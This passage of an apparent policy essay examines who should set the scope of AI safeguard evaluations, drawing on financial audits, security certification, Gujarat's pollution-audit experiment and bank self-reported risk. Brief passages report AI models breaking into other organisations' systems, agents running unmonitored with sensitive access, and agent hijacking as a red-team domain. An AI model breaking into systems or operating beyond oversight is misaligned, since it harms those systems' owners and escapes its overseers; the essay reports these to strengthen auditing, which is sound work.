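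A proper experiment would be possible but would need many safeguards. Suppose control over the terms raises the measured hold rate by 0.10 on average, and hold rates vary between safeguards with a standard deviation of 0.20. If each safeguard were randomly assigned to one set of terms, an 80% chance of detecting the effect would require about 126 safeguards. If each safeguard were instead tested under both sets of terms, in random order, about 20 would be enough, assuming the difference between the two results had a standard deviation of 0.15. The developers would have to leave the safeguards unchanged between the two tests, and the red teams shouldn't know who had set the terms.

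### Bad news that developers published

Developers also publish results that make them look worse. In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months, and made its earlier assessment of known chemical and biological threats less favourable as a result. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this last change "quiet", but the company published it in a 186-page document that anyone could search.

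In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critical commentary, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with voluntarily disclosing alarming facts, including a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run without restrictions or monitoring. A company that wanted only to look safe would have left that out. But outsiders can't tell what share of such cases Anthropic disclosed.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let an outside evaluator, METR, assess the risk from AI agents they used internally, in a pilot exercise that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI also published forecasts of GPT-5.4's behaviour that were no better than assuming nothing would change.

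Anthropic has since gone further. In October it began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, Akinai (2026) reported in a Japanese news article. This openness partly explains why so much of the published criticism concerns Anthropic. METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report only because the company wrote the report and shared it. An evaluator that counted published faults would therefore rank more open companies below secretive ones.

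Working with outsiders can also expose a company's good-faith mistakes. In July, after scanning about 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic staff came across them in August while gathering files for METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

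## What does auditing teach about letting the audited party set the scope?

Auditors in other industries often work from the client's account of what to examine. This works best when someone other than the client decides what a complete account would cover, and when the auditor has to report any gap as part of its conclusion. Financial auditing meets both conditions fairly well, but security certification, which AI companies are now borrowing from, often meets neither. A field experiment with polluting factories in India showed that auditors chosen and paid by the client may report falsely even when a regulator fixes the scope.

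### Financial audits

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and the auditor treats each figure as a set of claims, known as *management assertions*. A company that lists $10 million of inventory is asserting that the goods exist, that it owns them, that their value is right and that none are missing from the list. The auditor checks that the goods exist by picking entries in the books and looking for the items in the warehouse, and checks that the list is complete by picking items in the warehouse and looking for them in the books.

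Like an auditor, an evaluator of AI safeguards could check both what the developer lists and what it leaves out. The evaluator can test the developer's claims by attacking the listed safeguards. To find omissions, it has to start from another record, such as the product catalogue, customers' complaints or the tools that the company's agents can use. For example, if the catalogue includes an agent that reads email, the developer would struggle to justify leaving agent hijacking out of scope.

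Auditors also have detailed rules for clients that obstruct them. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), the Irish regulator's version of an international standard, sets out three kinds of modified opinion:

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor can't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

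An error is *material* if it is big enough to affect readers' decisions. It is *pervasive* if it goes beyond particular items, could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns something fundamental to understanding them. A qualified opinion approves the accounts "except for" the problem. An auditor that disclaims an opinion gives none and must explain why.

Management may restrict the audit after the auditor has accepted the job. If the restriction will probably lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, the auditor must:

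1. Ask management to remove it.
2. If management refuses, normally tell the board, and look for other ways to get the evidence.
3. If the evidence is still insufficient, qualify the opinion when the possible errors are material but not pervasive.
4. If they could be pervasive, withdraw from the audit, or disclaim an opinion if withdrawing isn't possible.

Suppose an auditor agrees to give an opinion on all the domains in the three-domain example, and the developer then forbids attacks on its agents. The auditor would ask for permission, go to the board and look for other evidence, such as customers' incident reports. If that failed, it could reasonably disclaim an opinion, since one of three equally important domains is a substantial proportion of the whole. The developer then couldn't present its 0.875 average for biology and cyber with the auditor's approval, because IAASA doesn't let an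 auditor disclaim an opinion on the whole and give a clean opinion on a part in the same report.

Desai describes a developer that disputes a serious vulnerability and pushes its evaluator to narrow the scope. A financial auditor under that pressure can cite a rule, but the White House accord's pledge to hire an external auditor comes with no such rule.

These rules depend on company law and accounting standards that define what a full set of accounts contains, so an auditor can recognise when a client has withheld part of it. A related standard, ISA 210, generally forbids auditors from accepting an engagement as an audit if they already expect the client's restrictions to force a disclaimer. But a client may openly commission a separate report on a single item, such as its stock. No law or standard defines a full set of safeguards for AI, so a developer could commission a report on biology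 alone from the outset, and the auditor would have no grounds to qualify its opinion over what the developer left out.

### Security certificates

Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of technology products, the vendor writes a *security target*. This document identifies the product and version, describes the threats and the security functions, and states assumptions about where and how customers will use it. An accredited laboratory then tests the product against that document. The vendor can therefore leave out a risky feature or assume that a customer's firewall will stop certain attacks.

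The main check on this is the *protection profile*, a set of minimum requirements that governments or groups of users write for one type of product. The US scheme accepts only evaluations against approved profiles. Since 2014, the countries that recognise each other's certificates have also limited automatic recognition mostly to shared profiles and the lower levels of evaluation. A firewall vendor can no longer easily get a certificate accepted if it doesn't cover the main things a firewall should do.

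However, a profile can assume too weak an attacker. Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate in October 2002, at the fourth of seven assurance levels. Microsoft had chosen a US government profile written for a well-managed setting where users weren't hostile and attempts to break in were casual or accidental. The profile also assumed that any computer communicating with the system was under the same management. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, soon pointed out that these assumptions excluded ordinary use of the internet.

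In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet by exploiting a flaw in a Windows 2000 and Windows XP networking service. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many customers hadn't installed it. Windows 2000's security certificate wasn't false, but it didn't cover hostile strangers on a network, the attackers most customers had to worry about. An AI developer that promises only to stop novices limits its claim in the same way, and an evaluator that wrote the promise for it could make the same mistake.

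SOC 2 is a security examination that companies often commission when they store or process other businesses' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) governs it. The company writes a description of its own system, and an accountant reports on whether the description is fair and whether the controls meet the criteria. The AICPA's criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. SOC 2 reports normally cover security, and the company chooses whether to add any of the others. It may also exclude the controls of a subcontractor, such as the supplier of its AI model, if the description discloses the exclusion.

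The accountant can qualify the report if the description is misleading, but the company still decides which product to describe. The AICPA also offers an examination of cybersecurity risk management across the whole company, which leaves less room to omit a weak product. Management still supplies the description and an assertion about it, according to the AICPA's *Reporting on an Entity's Cybersecurity Risk Management Program and Controls*.

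The AICPA is revising both sets of SOC 2 criteria. O'Bannon (2026) reported in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* that the public could comment on new criteria for controls until 15 January 2027. O'Bannon (2026) reported in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* that the institute also proposed new criteria for the company's description in November. The November proposal matters more for scope because the description determines what the audit covers.

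A company seeking certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, chooses which parts of its organisation to certify. It then writes a *statement of applicability*, which lists the controls it needs and justifies leaving out any of the 93 listed in the standard's 2022 edition. A reader who has the statement can see which controls are missing and question the reasons. But the statement covers only the certified parts, so a company that certifies one data centre needn't explain missing controls at another.

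### A certificate for AI agents

In October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, partnered to offer SOC 2 together with AIUC's certificate, AIUC-1. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported that the partners call the combined offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. SOC 2 covers the vendor's general controls, while AIUC-1 adds risks specific to agents, including hijacking and unauthorised actions.

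*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser, examines a certificate with more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. An outside auditor collects evidence once a year. AIUC, rather than the vendor, runs technical tests every quarter, which suits products that change quickly. But the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results.

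AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to certify, and which tools, data flows and uses to include. Certifying one agent leaves out a lot of the risk if it shares tools with others. Schellman, the first auditor AIUC accredited, warns that an agent's wrong decision can cascade across connected systems. If a vendor's customer service agent withstands 95% of hijacking attempts and its web browsing agent withstands half, the vendor could certify only the customer service agent, even if both can reach the same customer records.

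Vendors also choose their auditors, who compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC's founders reply that they have reason to be strict because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses.

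Their reply is reasonable for the agents AIUC insures. An insurer that is too lenient will pay more claims, though it can protect itself by charging more or covering less. It has much less reason to worry about a weak agent that the vendor never submitted. If the insurance covers only the customer service agent, AIUC pays nothing when someone hijacks the browsing agent.

Certified companies and their certifiers may also make broader claims than the certificate supports. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reports on a company that has a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate, and whose platform supports AIUC-1 audits. An AIUC co-founder said this meant auditors could "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". A buyer would still need to know which agents, tools and model version a certificate covers.

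### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when factories no longer choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor each year. Auditors visited three times a year and sent the state's pollution regulator readings for a set list of air and water pollutants. As safeguards, the regulator already recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

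These safeguards achieved little. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably never took all the readings. Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable.

The sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system for two years and left the other 240 under the usual one. The reform had four parts:

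- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, which had to accept it.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The paper calls these visits *backchecks*.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

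Late in the second year, the same colleges also took readings at some plants under the usual system, which let Duflo and colleagues compare auditors' honesty in the two groups.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors put just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Independent dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
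| Auditors' average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the dust limit, while independent teams found that 59% exceeded it. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some continued, since auditors in the reformed system still reported far more dust readings just below the limit than the independent teams found.

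Better auditors don't seem to explain the improvement. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed system.

The plants then became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution fell less and the change was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. The share of readings within the limits rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

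A few extremely dirty plants in the usual system account for part of the measured difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the reform's parts, because every plant in the reformed system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when accuracy pay began, so the pay probably helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts also reinforce each other. A plant can bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checks the readings, and an auditor that depends on plants for repeat business has reason to be lenient even if the readings are checked.

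### What carries over to AI

The reform changed who chose and paid the auditor, but not what the auditor measured. Under both systems, regulations specified the pollutants to measure and the format of the report, so a plant couldn't ask its auditor to leave out dust. If it could have, an honest auditor would have reported the other pollutants accurately. Likewise, an evaluator that is randomly assigned and centrally paid, but tests only biology and cyber misuse, would honestly report the same flattering average of 0.875.

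Plants kept some control over the audit conditions. They knew the date of each visit in advance and could run their pollution controls harder that day. They could also skip submitting an audit and risk a penalty, as roughly 30% did in a given year under either system. Pollution still fell. This suggests that honest auditors can do some good even when the client can influence the result in a few ways, but it doesn't show what would happen if the client set the scope.

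The finding about payment probably applies more widely. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia on companies rated by two credit agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform enacted in any industry that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

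Backchecks would be harder to use for AI. Two competent teams that measure dust from the same chimney should get similar results, but red teams differ in skill, so a second team may break a safeguard that the first honestly reported it could not break. Even if two equally skilled teams each ran 30 independent trials on a safeguard with a true hold rate of 0.80, the difference between their results would have a standard deviation of about 0.10 by chance alone. An evaluator's pay could depend on backchecks only if both teams used the same attacks or ran many more trials.

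Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, and more volunteered for the reformed system than it needed. OpenAI's embedded programme has four assessors, with different specialities. Gujarat's plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten of them in the year before the experiment. A developer that can ignore a bad report without penalty would have less reason to improve its safeguards.

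### The case for letting clients set the scope

A client usually knows its own system much better than an auditor does. A SOC 2 auditor that had to work out a company's networks, suppliers and data flows from scratch would spend much of its budget describing them and might still get them wrong. An AI evaluator may not know that a product exists. Gujarat's regulator could set the scope without the audited firms' help because everyone already knew which pollutants mattered. AI harms change faster, and a list a regulator fixed several years ago might have omitted agent hijacking.

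The developer's greater knowledge of its system is a good reason to have it write the first description, but not to let it decide the final one. Managers also know more than auditors about a company's accounts, and they write the first version. The auditor can still look for missing items and refuse to give a clean opinion if managers block the search.

A written boundary is also better than a vague promise of security, because readers can see what the client left out. Shapiro could criticise the Windows 2000 evaluation ten months before Blaster because its assumptions were in a public document. But many customers know only that a product has a certificate. The boundary helps them only if someone reads it for them, or if the auditor puts the main omissions in the headline result, as a financial auditor does in a qualified opinion.

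Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to define their own measures and criteria instead of just checking the company's, and to adjust the scope as problems emerge. They also want audits to examine the company as a whole, because testing one component in isolation can lead to the wrong conclusion about overall risk. Each report would state its scope and one of four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies more on what the company tells it, and only at the highest could the auditor rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels aren't yet feasible, so for now even a good auditor will have to take some of the company's description on trust.

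Auditors who set the scope have their own interests. If their fee rises with each domain they test, they gain from adding domains that hardly matter. A flat fee like Gujarat's removes that incentive but rewards the auditor for doing as little as possible, so someone still has to check the auditor's work.

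## What happened when banks, utilities and polluters reported their own risk?

Regulators have long relied on banks, energy networks and polluting factories to report on themselves, and have tried various rules to keep the reports honest. Large banks understated their risks, especially when they were short of capital. American polluters who reported their own violations mostly reported paperwork faults. Britain's energy regulator offered companies a menu of payments under which, in theory, they earned the most by reporting honestly, but later replaced it.

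### Banks that measure their own trading risk

A bank must fund part of its business with shareholders' money, called *capital*, so that losses fall on shareholders before depositors. Banks find capital expensive and usually want to hold less. Since the 1990s, regulators have let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital their trading requires. The bank estimates its *value at risk*, the loss it is 99% confident it won't exceed over the next ten days. As the Chicago Fed explains, regulators then require capital of at least three times that figure. This approach uses the bank's better knowledge of its own portfolio, but it also rewards the bank for reporting a low number.

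To discourage that, regulators check the model against results. Each quarter, under a rule described by the OCC, a US bank regulator, the bank looks back over 250 trading days and counts *exceptions*, days on which it lost more than its stated one-day value at risk. International guidelines from the Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators, set the consequences:

| Exceptions in a year | Zone | Capital multiplier | Other consequences |
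|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3 | None |
| 5–9 | Yellow | Between 3 and 4 | The bank must show that its model is sound |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | The bank may lose permission to use its model |

An honest bank should average 2.5 exceptions a year, and has about an 11% chance of five or more through bad luck. If trading results follow a bell curve, a bank that understates its value at risk by 12% should average about five, but still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone.

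The higher multiplier is a weak punishment. An honest bank holds capital equal to three times its true value at risk. A bank that reports only three quarters of the true figure holds 2.25 times the true figure until the regulator reacts. Even at the maximum multiplier of four, it holds 0.75 × 4 = 3 times the true figure, the same as the honest bank. Its main reasons not to cheat are the extra scrutiny and the risk of losing permission to use its own model.

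*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested whether banks under-report their risk, using 497 quarterly reports from 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, meaning days when losses exceed the bank's own value-at-risk estimate. The overall average was close to that, at 0.54, but it was 0.09 in 2002–2006 and 1.52 in the crisis years of 2007–2009.

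Falling markets could explain that rise, so Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter, and each bank with its own usual record. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. A bank with less capital might take more or less risk, but a bank that reported honestly would adjust its stated limit to match, so exceptions should stay at one day in a hundred. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same fall in capital went with 4.35 more exceptions, so the reports were least reliable during the crisis, when regulators most needed them.

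Some banks may have had bad models that failed just as their capital ran low. Begley and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing banks just below the threshold of the yellow zone with banks just above it. A bank about to enter the zone has a stronger reason to be careful than one that already expects the extra scrutiny. Banks with two or three exceptions in the past three quarters averaged 0.50 exceptions in the next quarter, and banks with four to seven averaged 2.48. Model quality probably doesn't change so abruptly between three exceptions and four. But the yellow group had only 24 observations, and a bank with a poor model will tend to have one bad quarter after another, so the link with low capital is stronger evidence than this comparison.

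Begley and colleagues estimate that a bank with capital one standard deviation below that of a truthful bank understated its value at risk by roughly 20%, which would cut the capital it needed for trading by the same proportion. A bank desperate for capital today may accept a higher requirement next year, when it might be able to raise the money more cheaply. A fixed penalty doesn't account for that willingness. An AI developer short of cash, or about to lose a large customer to a rival's new model, would face a similar temptation to understate its risk.

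### The proposal to let banks name their own limit

*The Pre-Commitment Approach*, by two Federal Reserve economists (Kupiec and O'Brien, 1997), proposed that a bank choose its own capital requirement for trading and pay a known penalty if its losses exceeded that amount. Regulators would not have needed to approve a model. The Federal Reserve Board had already asked for comments on the idea in the Federal Register (1995).

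A simple example shows why a bank might choose honestly. Suppose its quarterly trading results follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $100 million. Each dollar of capital costs the bank two cents for the quarter, and the regulator charges $2 for every dollar of loss beyond the commitment. Committing one more dollar therefore costs the bank two cents and saves it $2 if its losses exceed the commitment, so the bank breaks even on that dollar when the chance of such a loss is 1%. It commits $233 million, its true 99% limit.

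| Commitment | Cost of capital | Average penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $3.0 million | $5.9 million | $8.9 million |
| $233 million | $4.7 million | $0.7 million | $5.3 million |
| $300 million | $6.0 million | $0.1 million | $6.1 million |

The payment works like a proper scoring rule, except that it gets the bank to reveal a limit instead of a probability. It costs the regulator nothing, and the regulator doesn't have to inspect the bank's model, which is an advantage when the bank has better modellers.

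However, the bank's choice depends on what capital costs it. If each dollar costs six cents instead of two, the same bank commits only $188 million, which its losses will exceed 3% of the time. A regulator that didn't know the bank's cost of capital would think the bank had become safer, even though its trading hadn't changed.

The penalty also comes due right after a large loss, when the bank may not be able to pay. If the bank expects to avoid half of every penalty through bankruptcy, it will commit $205 million. In Kupiec and O'Brien's model, the price of deposit insurance doesn't rise with the bank's risk. This gives shareholders another reason to take risks, because the insurer bears part of the loss. Regulators kept the internal-models rule.

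An AI developer could make a similar commitment by stating the maximum number of successful attacks it expects in 100 trials and paying a penalty for any beyond that. The payment would be due within days of the test, and a large company could afford it. The rule would be much less useful for a catastrophe because the developer might be unable to pay, as with a bank that is already insolvent.

### Banks that estimate the risk of their own loans

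A loan may take years to go bad, unlike trading losses, which show up daily. The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let large banks make their own estimates of each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. Regulators approved the banks' estimation models in advance, and a standard formula turned each estimate into a capital requirement.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested these estimates using the gradual introduction of the new system in Germany. Banks moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time as regulators approved their models. For several years, the same bank had some loans for which its estimates determined its capital requirement and others for which they had no effect on it. Different banks also lent to the same company under different rules, while all estimating the chance that the company would default in the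 next year.

Banks' estimates of the same company's chance of default in the same year were 22–29% lower when those estimates affected how much capital the bank needed. At the median estimate, a 0.38% chance of default, a bank needed €5.19 million of capital for an unsecured €100 million loan. Correcting the understatement would have raised that to between €5.85 million and €6.09 million.

Banks understated default risk most, proportionally, for the loans they rated safest, where a small change in the estimate reduces required capital the most. In the safest quarter, banks reported an average default chance of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. In the riskiest quarter, the default rate was only about 1.2 times the reported rate. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured loans in their sample by €34.7 billion,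 or 76%.

Honest mistakes could explain part of this. If several banks assess the same company, the most optimistic one may offer the best terms and win the loan, so the loans a bank makes will tend to be the ones it was too optimistic about. But the banks charged higher interest on loans under the new system than on comparable loans outside it, while reporting that the borrowers were less likely to default. That suggests the lending staff knew about risks that were missing from the regulatory figures. The interest rate data cover only a small subset of the loans.

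The differences between banks mostly fit a motive to save capital. Banks with less capital reported lower risks for the same borrower, as did banks that depended more on lending for their income. Larger banks understated risk less, which fits poorly with the theory that sophisticated banks gamed the rules best. But larger banks may have had other ways to save capital.

The understatement was also concentrated in new loans. In 2010, banks' estimates understated actual defaults by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Banks didn't noticeably lower their estimates for an existing borrower when its loan moved to the new system, perhaps because a regulator would have spotted the change. A supervisor that looked only for revised estimates would therefore have missed the understatement.

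*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the risks that 15 large US banks reported for loans they shared. Because the banks were lending to the same borrower, their estimates of its default risk should have been about the same. Banks with less capital reported lower risks than banks with more, by up to one percentage point. For a typical loan, that difference could change the *risk-weighted assets*, the figure that determines required capital, by 33%. Slides on the same research, with the same title, put the effect at up to 20%.

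A bank's estimates also moved with its own capital over time, and the pattern was stronger for privately held borrowers, about which outsiders know less. This suggests that low-capital banks were not just less cautious by temperament. Their interest rates also tracked the risks they reported less closely. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), warns of the "perils of regulation premised on self-reporting".

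Plosser and Santos found more bias in the estimates for risky borrowers, whereas Behn and colleagues found more in those for safe ones. The two results may be compatible. A safe borrower's estimated probability of default is very low, so changing it by a fraction of a percentage point is a large proportional error. A risky borrower's estimate has to fall by several times as much to save the same capital.

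Bank regulators have since become less willing to rely on such models. Behn and colleagues describe an international reform package, agreed in 2017, that sets minimum default estimates and limits how far a bank's model can lower its capital requirement below the standard one. In March 2026, US agencies proposed going further by ending the use of internal models for credit and operational risk, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*. Banks could still use them for trading risk, where results arrive every day, but Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains that they would need a supervisor's approval and a sufficiently robust model for each trading desk.

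Standard requirements have a drawback too, because they ignore differences in risk. Before Basel II, a bank needed the same capital for a loan to a very safe company as for a loan to a shaky one, which gave it little reason to prefer the safe company. An evaluator that ignored developers' declarations and tested every domain equally would lose information in the same way.

### The energy regulator's menu

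Ofgem regulates Britain's gas and electricity networks, which are local monopolies. It decides how much they may collect from customers, partly by estimating what they need to spend. If Ofgem accepted a company's forecast and let it keep whatever it didn't spend, a company that expected to spend £110 million would forecast more.

Ofgem's *Information Quality Incentive* tried to remove that reason to exaggerate. It offered each company a menu, and the company's spending forecast determined which terms it got:

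1. Ofgem made its own estimate of what the company should spend.
2. The company submitted its forecast.
3. Ofgem set an allowance three quarters of the way from the company's forecast to its own estimate.
4. The company kept a share of any spending below the allowance and bore the same share of any spending above it. A lower forecast earned a larger share.
5. The company also received an upfront reward or penalty that depended on its forecast.

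The menu below uses this structure with made-up figures. Ofgem's estimate is £100 million. A company that forecasts £100 million keeps 40% of any saving and gets £2.5 million upfront. If it forecasts £110 million, it keeps 35% and gets about £1.4 million upfront. If it forecasts £120 million, it keeps 30% and gets nothing upfront. The entries show the company's total gain or loss in millions of pounds.

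| Actual spending | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **2.50** | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| 110 | −1.50 | **−1.25** | −1.50 |
| 120 | −5.50 | −4.75 | **−4.50** |

In each row, the company does best in the column that matches its actual spending. For example, a company that forecasts and spends £110 million gets an allowance of £102.5 million. It bears 35% of the £7.5 million overspend, or about £2.6 million, and the upfront payment reduces its loss to £1.25 million. If it forecasts £120 million instead, it gets a higher allowance but loses the upfront payment, and ends up £250,000 worse off.

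In this menu, a forecast that is wrong by £*d* million costs the company £0.0025*d*² million. Like the penalty under the quadratic scoring rule, this one grows with the square of the error and is therefore weak when errors are small. An error of £10 million costs only £250,000, and an error of £2 million costs £10,000. The penalty would do little to deter a company that had any other reason to inflate its forecast.

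Networks had another reason to inflate their forecasts, because the forecasts could influence Ofgem's own estimate. Utility Week reports that companies whose first plans weren't good enough for early approval had to submit new ones. Ofgem then set the benchmark by combining the new plans with its own cost estimates, which it gave more weight. Suppose the company that will spend £110 million forecasts £120 million, and this persuades Ofgem to raise its estimate from £100 million to £104 million. The company then roughly breaks even instead of losing £1.25 million. The menu rewards honesty only if the company can't influence the regulator's estimate, but the regulator needs such a menu because it knows less than the company.

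Consultants for the network companies argued over the details from early on. Frontier Economics, working for one company, proposed limiting companies' freedom to revise their bids and rewarding lower forecasts more strongly. *Review of Frontier on IQI* (2008), written by the rival consultancy NERA for another network company, examined both ideas. Paying extra for low forecasts can remove the menu's incentive to forecast honestly. In the example above, a bonus of £50,000 for every £1 million cut from the forecast would lead every company to understate its expected spending by £10 million.

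The upfront payments were also contentious. Adding the same sum to all of them doesn't affect honesty, so the theory doesn't determine how generous they should be. British Gas, which pays the networks to deliver its electricity, challenged an adjustment that Ofgem had made to these rewards and penalties. Oxera's *Electricity distribution* reports that Britain's competition authority partly agreed and cut what the networks could collect by about £105 million over the period, which was less than 0.4% of their revenue.

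By 2018 Ofgem was considering whether to repair the scheme. Its *Business plans and totex incentive workshop* (2018) set out one option that would make the scheme simpler and less influenced by companies' forecasts. Ofgem would publish the menu in advance, drop the three-quarters rule, and make rewards fall faster as forecasts became less accurate. These changes address the main weaknesses in the example, which are the small penalty for modest errors and the company's influence on the benchmark.

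Ofgem eventually came to rely more on judging a company's business plan and less on a formula that makes the company reveal its costs. For the next round of electricity price controls, Oxera (2020) reports, it proposed "confidence-dependent" shares, under which a company keeps more of its savings where Ofgem is more confident in the cost estimate. A separate Business Plan Incentive would reward ambitious, high-quality plans. According to Oxera (2025), that incentive is still part of Ofgem's price controls and rewards credible, efficient plans.

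It is hard to tell whether the menu made forecasts more honest, because a company that spends less than it forecast may have inflated its forecast or may have found a cheaper way to do the work, as Ofgem wanted. Economists could catch banks understating risk by comparing several banks' estimates of the same borrower's chance of default. Network companies' forecasts can't be compared as well because no two networks serve the same area.

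### Polluters who report themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a different bargain for companies that find their own violations. Its fines have two parts. One takes back what the company gained by breaking the rules, such as the cost of a filter it never bought. The other punishes the violation according to its gravity. Under the *Audit Policy*, which dates from 1995, the EPA waives the punitive part if the company:

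- finds the violation through a systematic audit programme, before the government or a private plaintiff prompts it
- discloses it within 21 days
- corrects it within 60 days and takes steps to prevent another
- cooperates with the agency

A company that found the violation some other way but meets the remaining conditions gets a 75% reduction. Repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm don't qualify. The company always has to pay back its gains.

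By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 sites, which the EPA presented as a success. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared about 3,400 disclosed violations in 137 Audit Policy cases with violations the EPA found through ordinary enforcement between 1994 and 1999.

| | Audit Policy | Ordinary enforcement |
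|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping faults | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any reduction | $5,674 | $17,800 in agency cases, $527,236 in court cases |

Companies mostly reported missing paperwork. The telephone company GTE, for example, disclosed 511 failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The fines suggest that most missing reports were not serious, though some can be, since firefighters may need to know what is in a building. Even for the same kind of violation, self-reported cases usually carried smaller fines than other cases.

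The structure of the fines may explain much of this. A company that reports a violation avoids the punitive part of the fine and pays only the rest, while one that stays silent pays the full fine if the EPA finds the violation on its own. Reporting therefore saves money only if the company thinks its chance of being caught is greater than the non-punitive share of the fine. For GTE, the punitive part was $2.38 million and the gain from not filing was $52,264, so the punitive part was about 98% of the total. Reporting made sense if GTE thought it had more than about a 2% chance of being caught. A factory that had saved a lot of money by not treating its waste might find that half its fine was repayment of those savings, and would report only if it thought the chance was above 50%.

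Pfaff and Sanchirico discuss other explanations. Emissions may be more expensive to detect than missing forms, and a company that admits to illegal emissions may give its neighbours evidence for a lawsuit. Some companies may also have reported minor violations to appear cooperative and keep inspectors away from worse ones. EPA staff gave no clear answer on whether this would work.

The figures also don't show that companies ignored their serious violations. A company might find a leak, fix it and tell nobody, which would reduce pollution but not appear in the EPA's count. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore suggest reducing fines whenever a company's own investigation helps to uncover a violation, even if the company didn't volunteer it, so that companies have less to fear from investigating.

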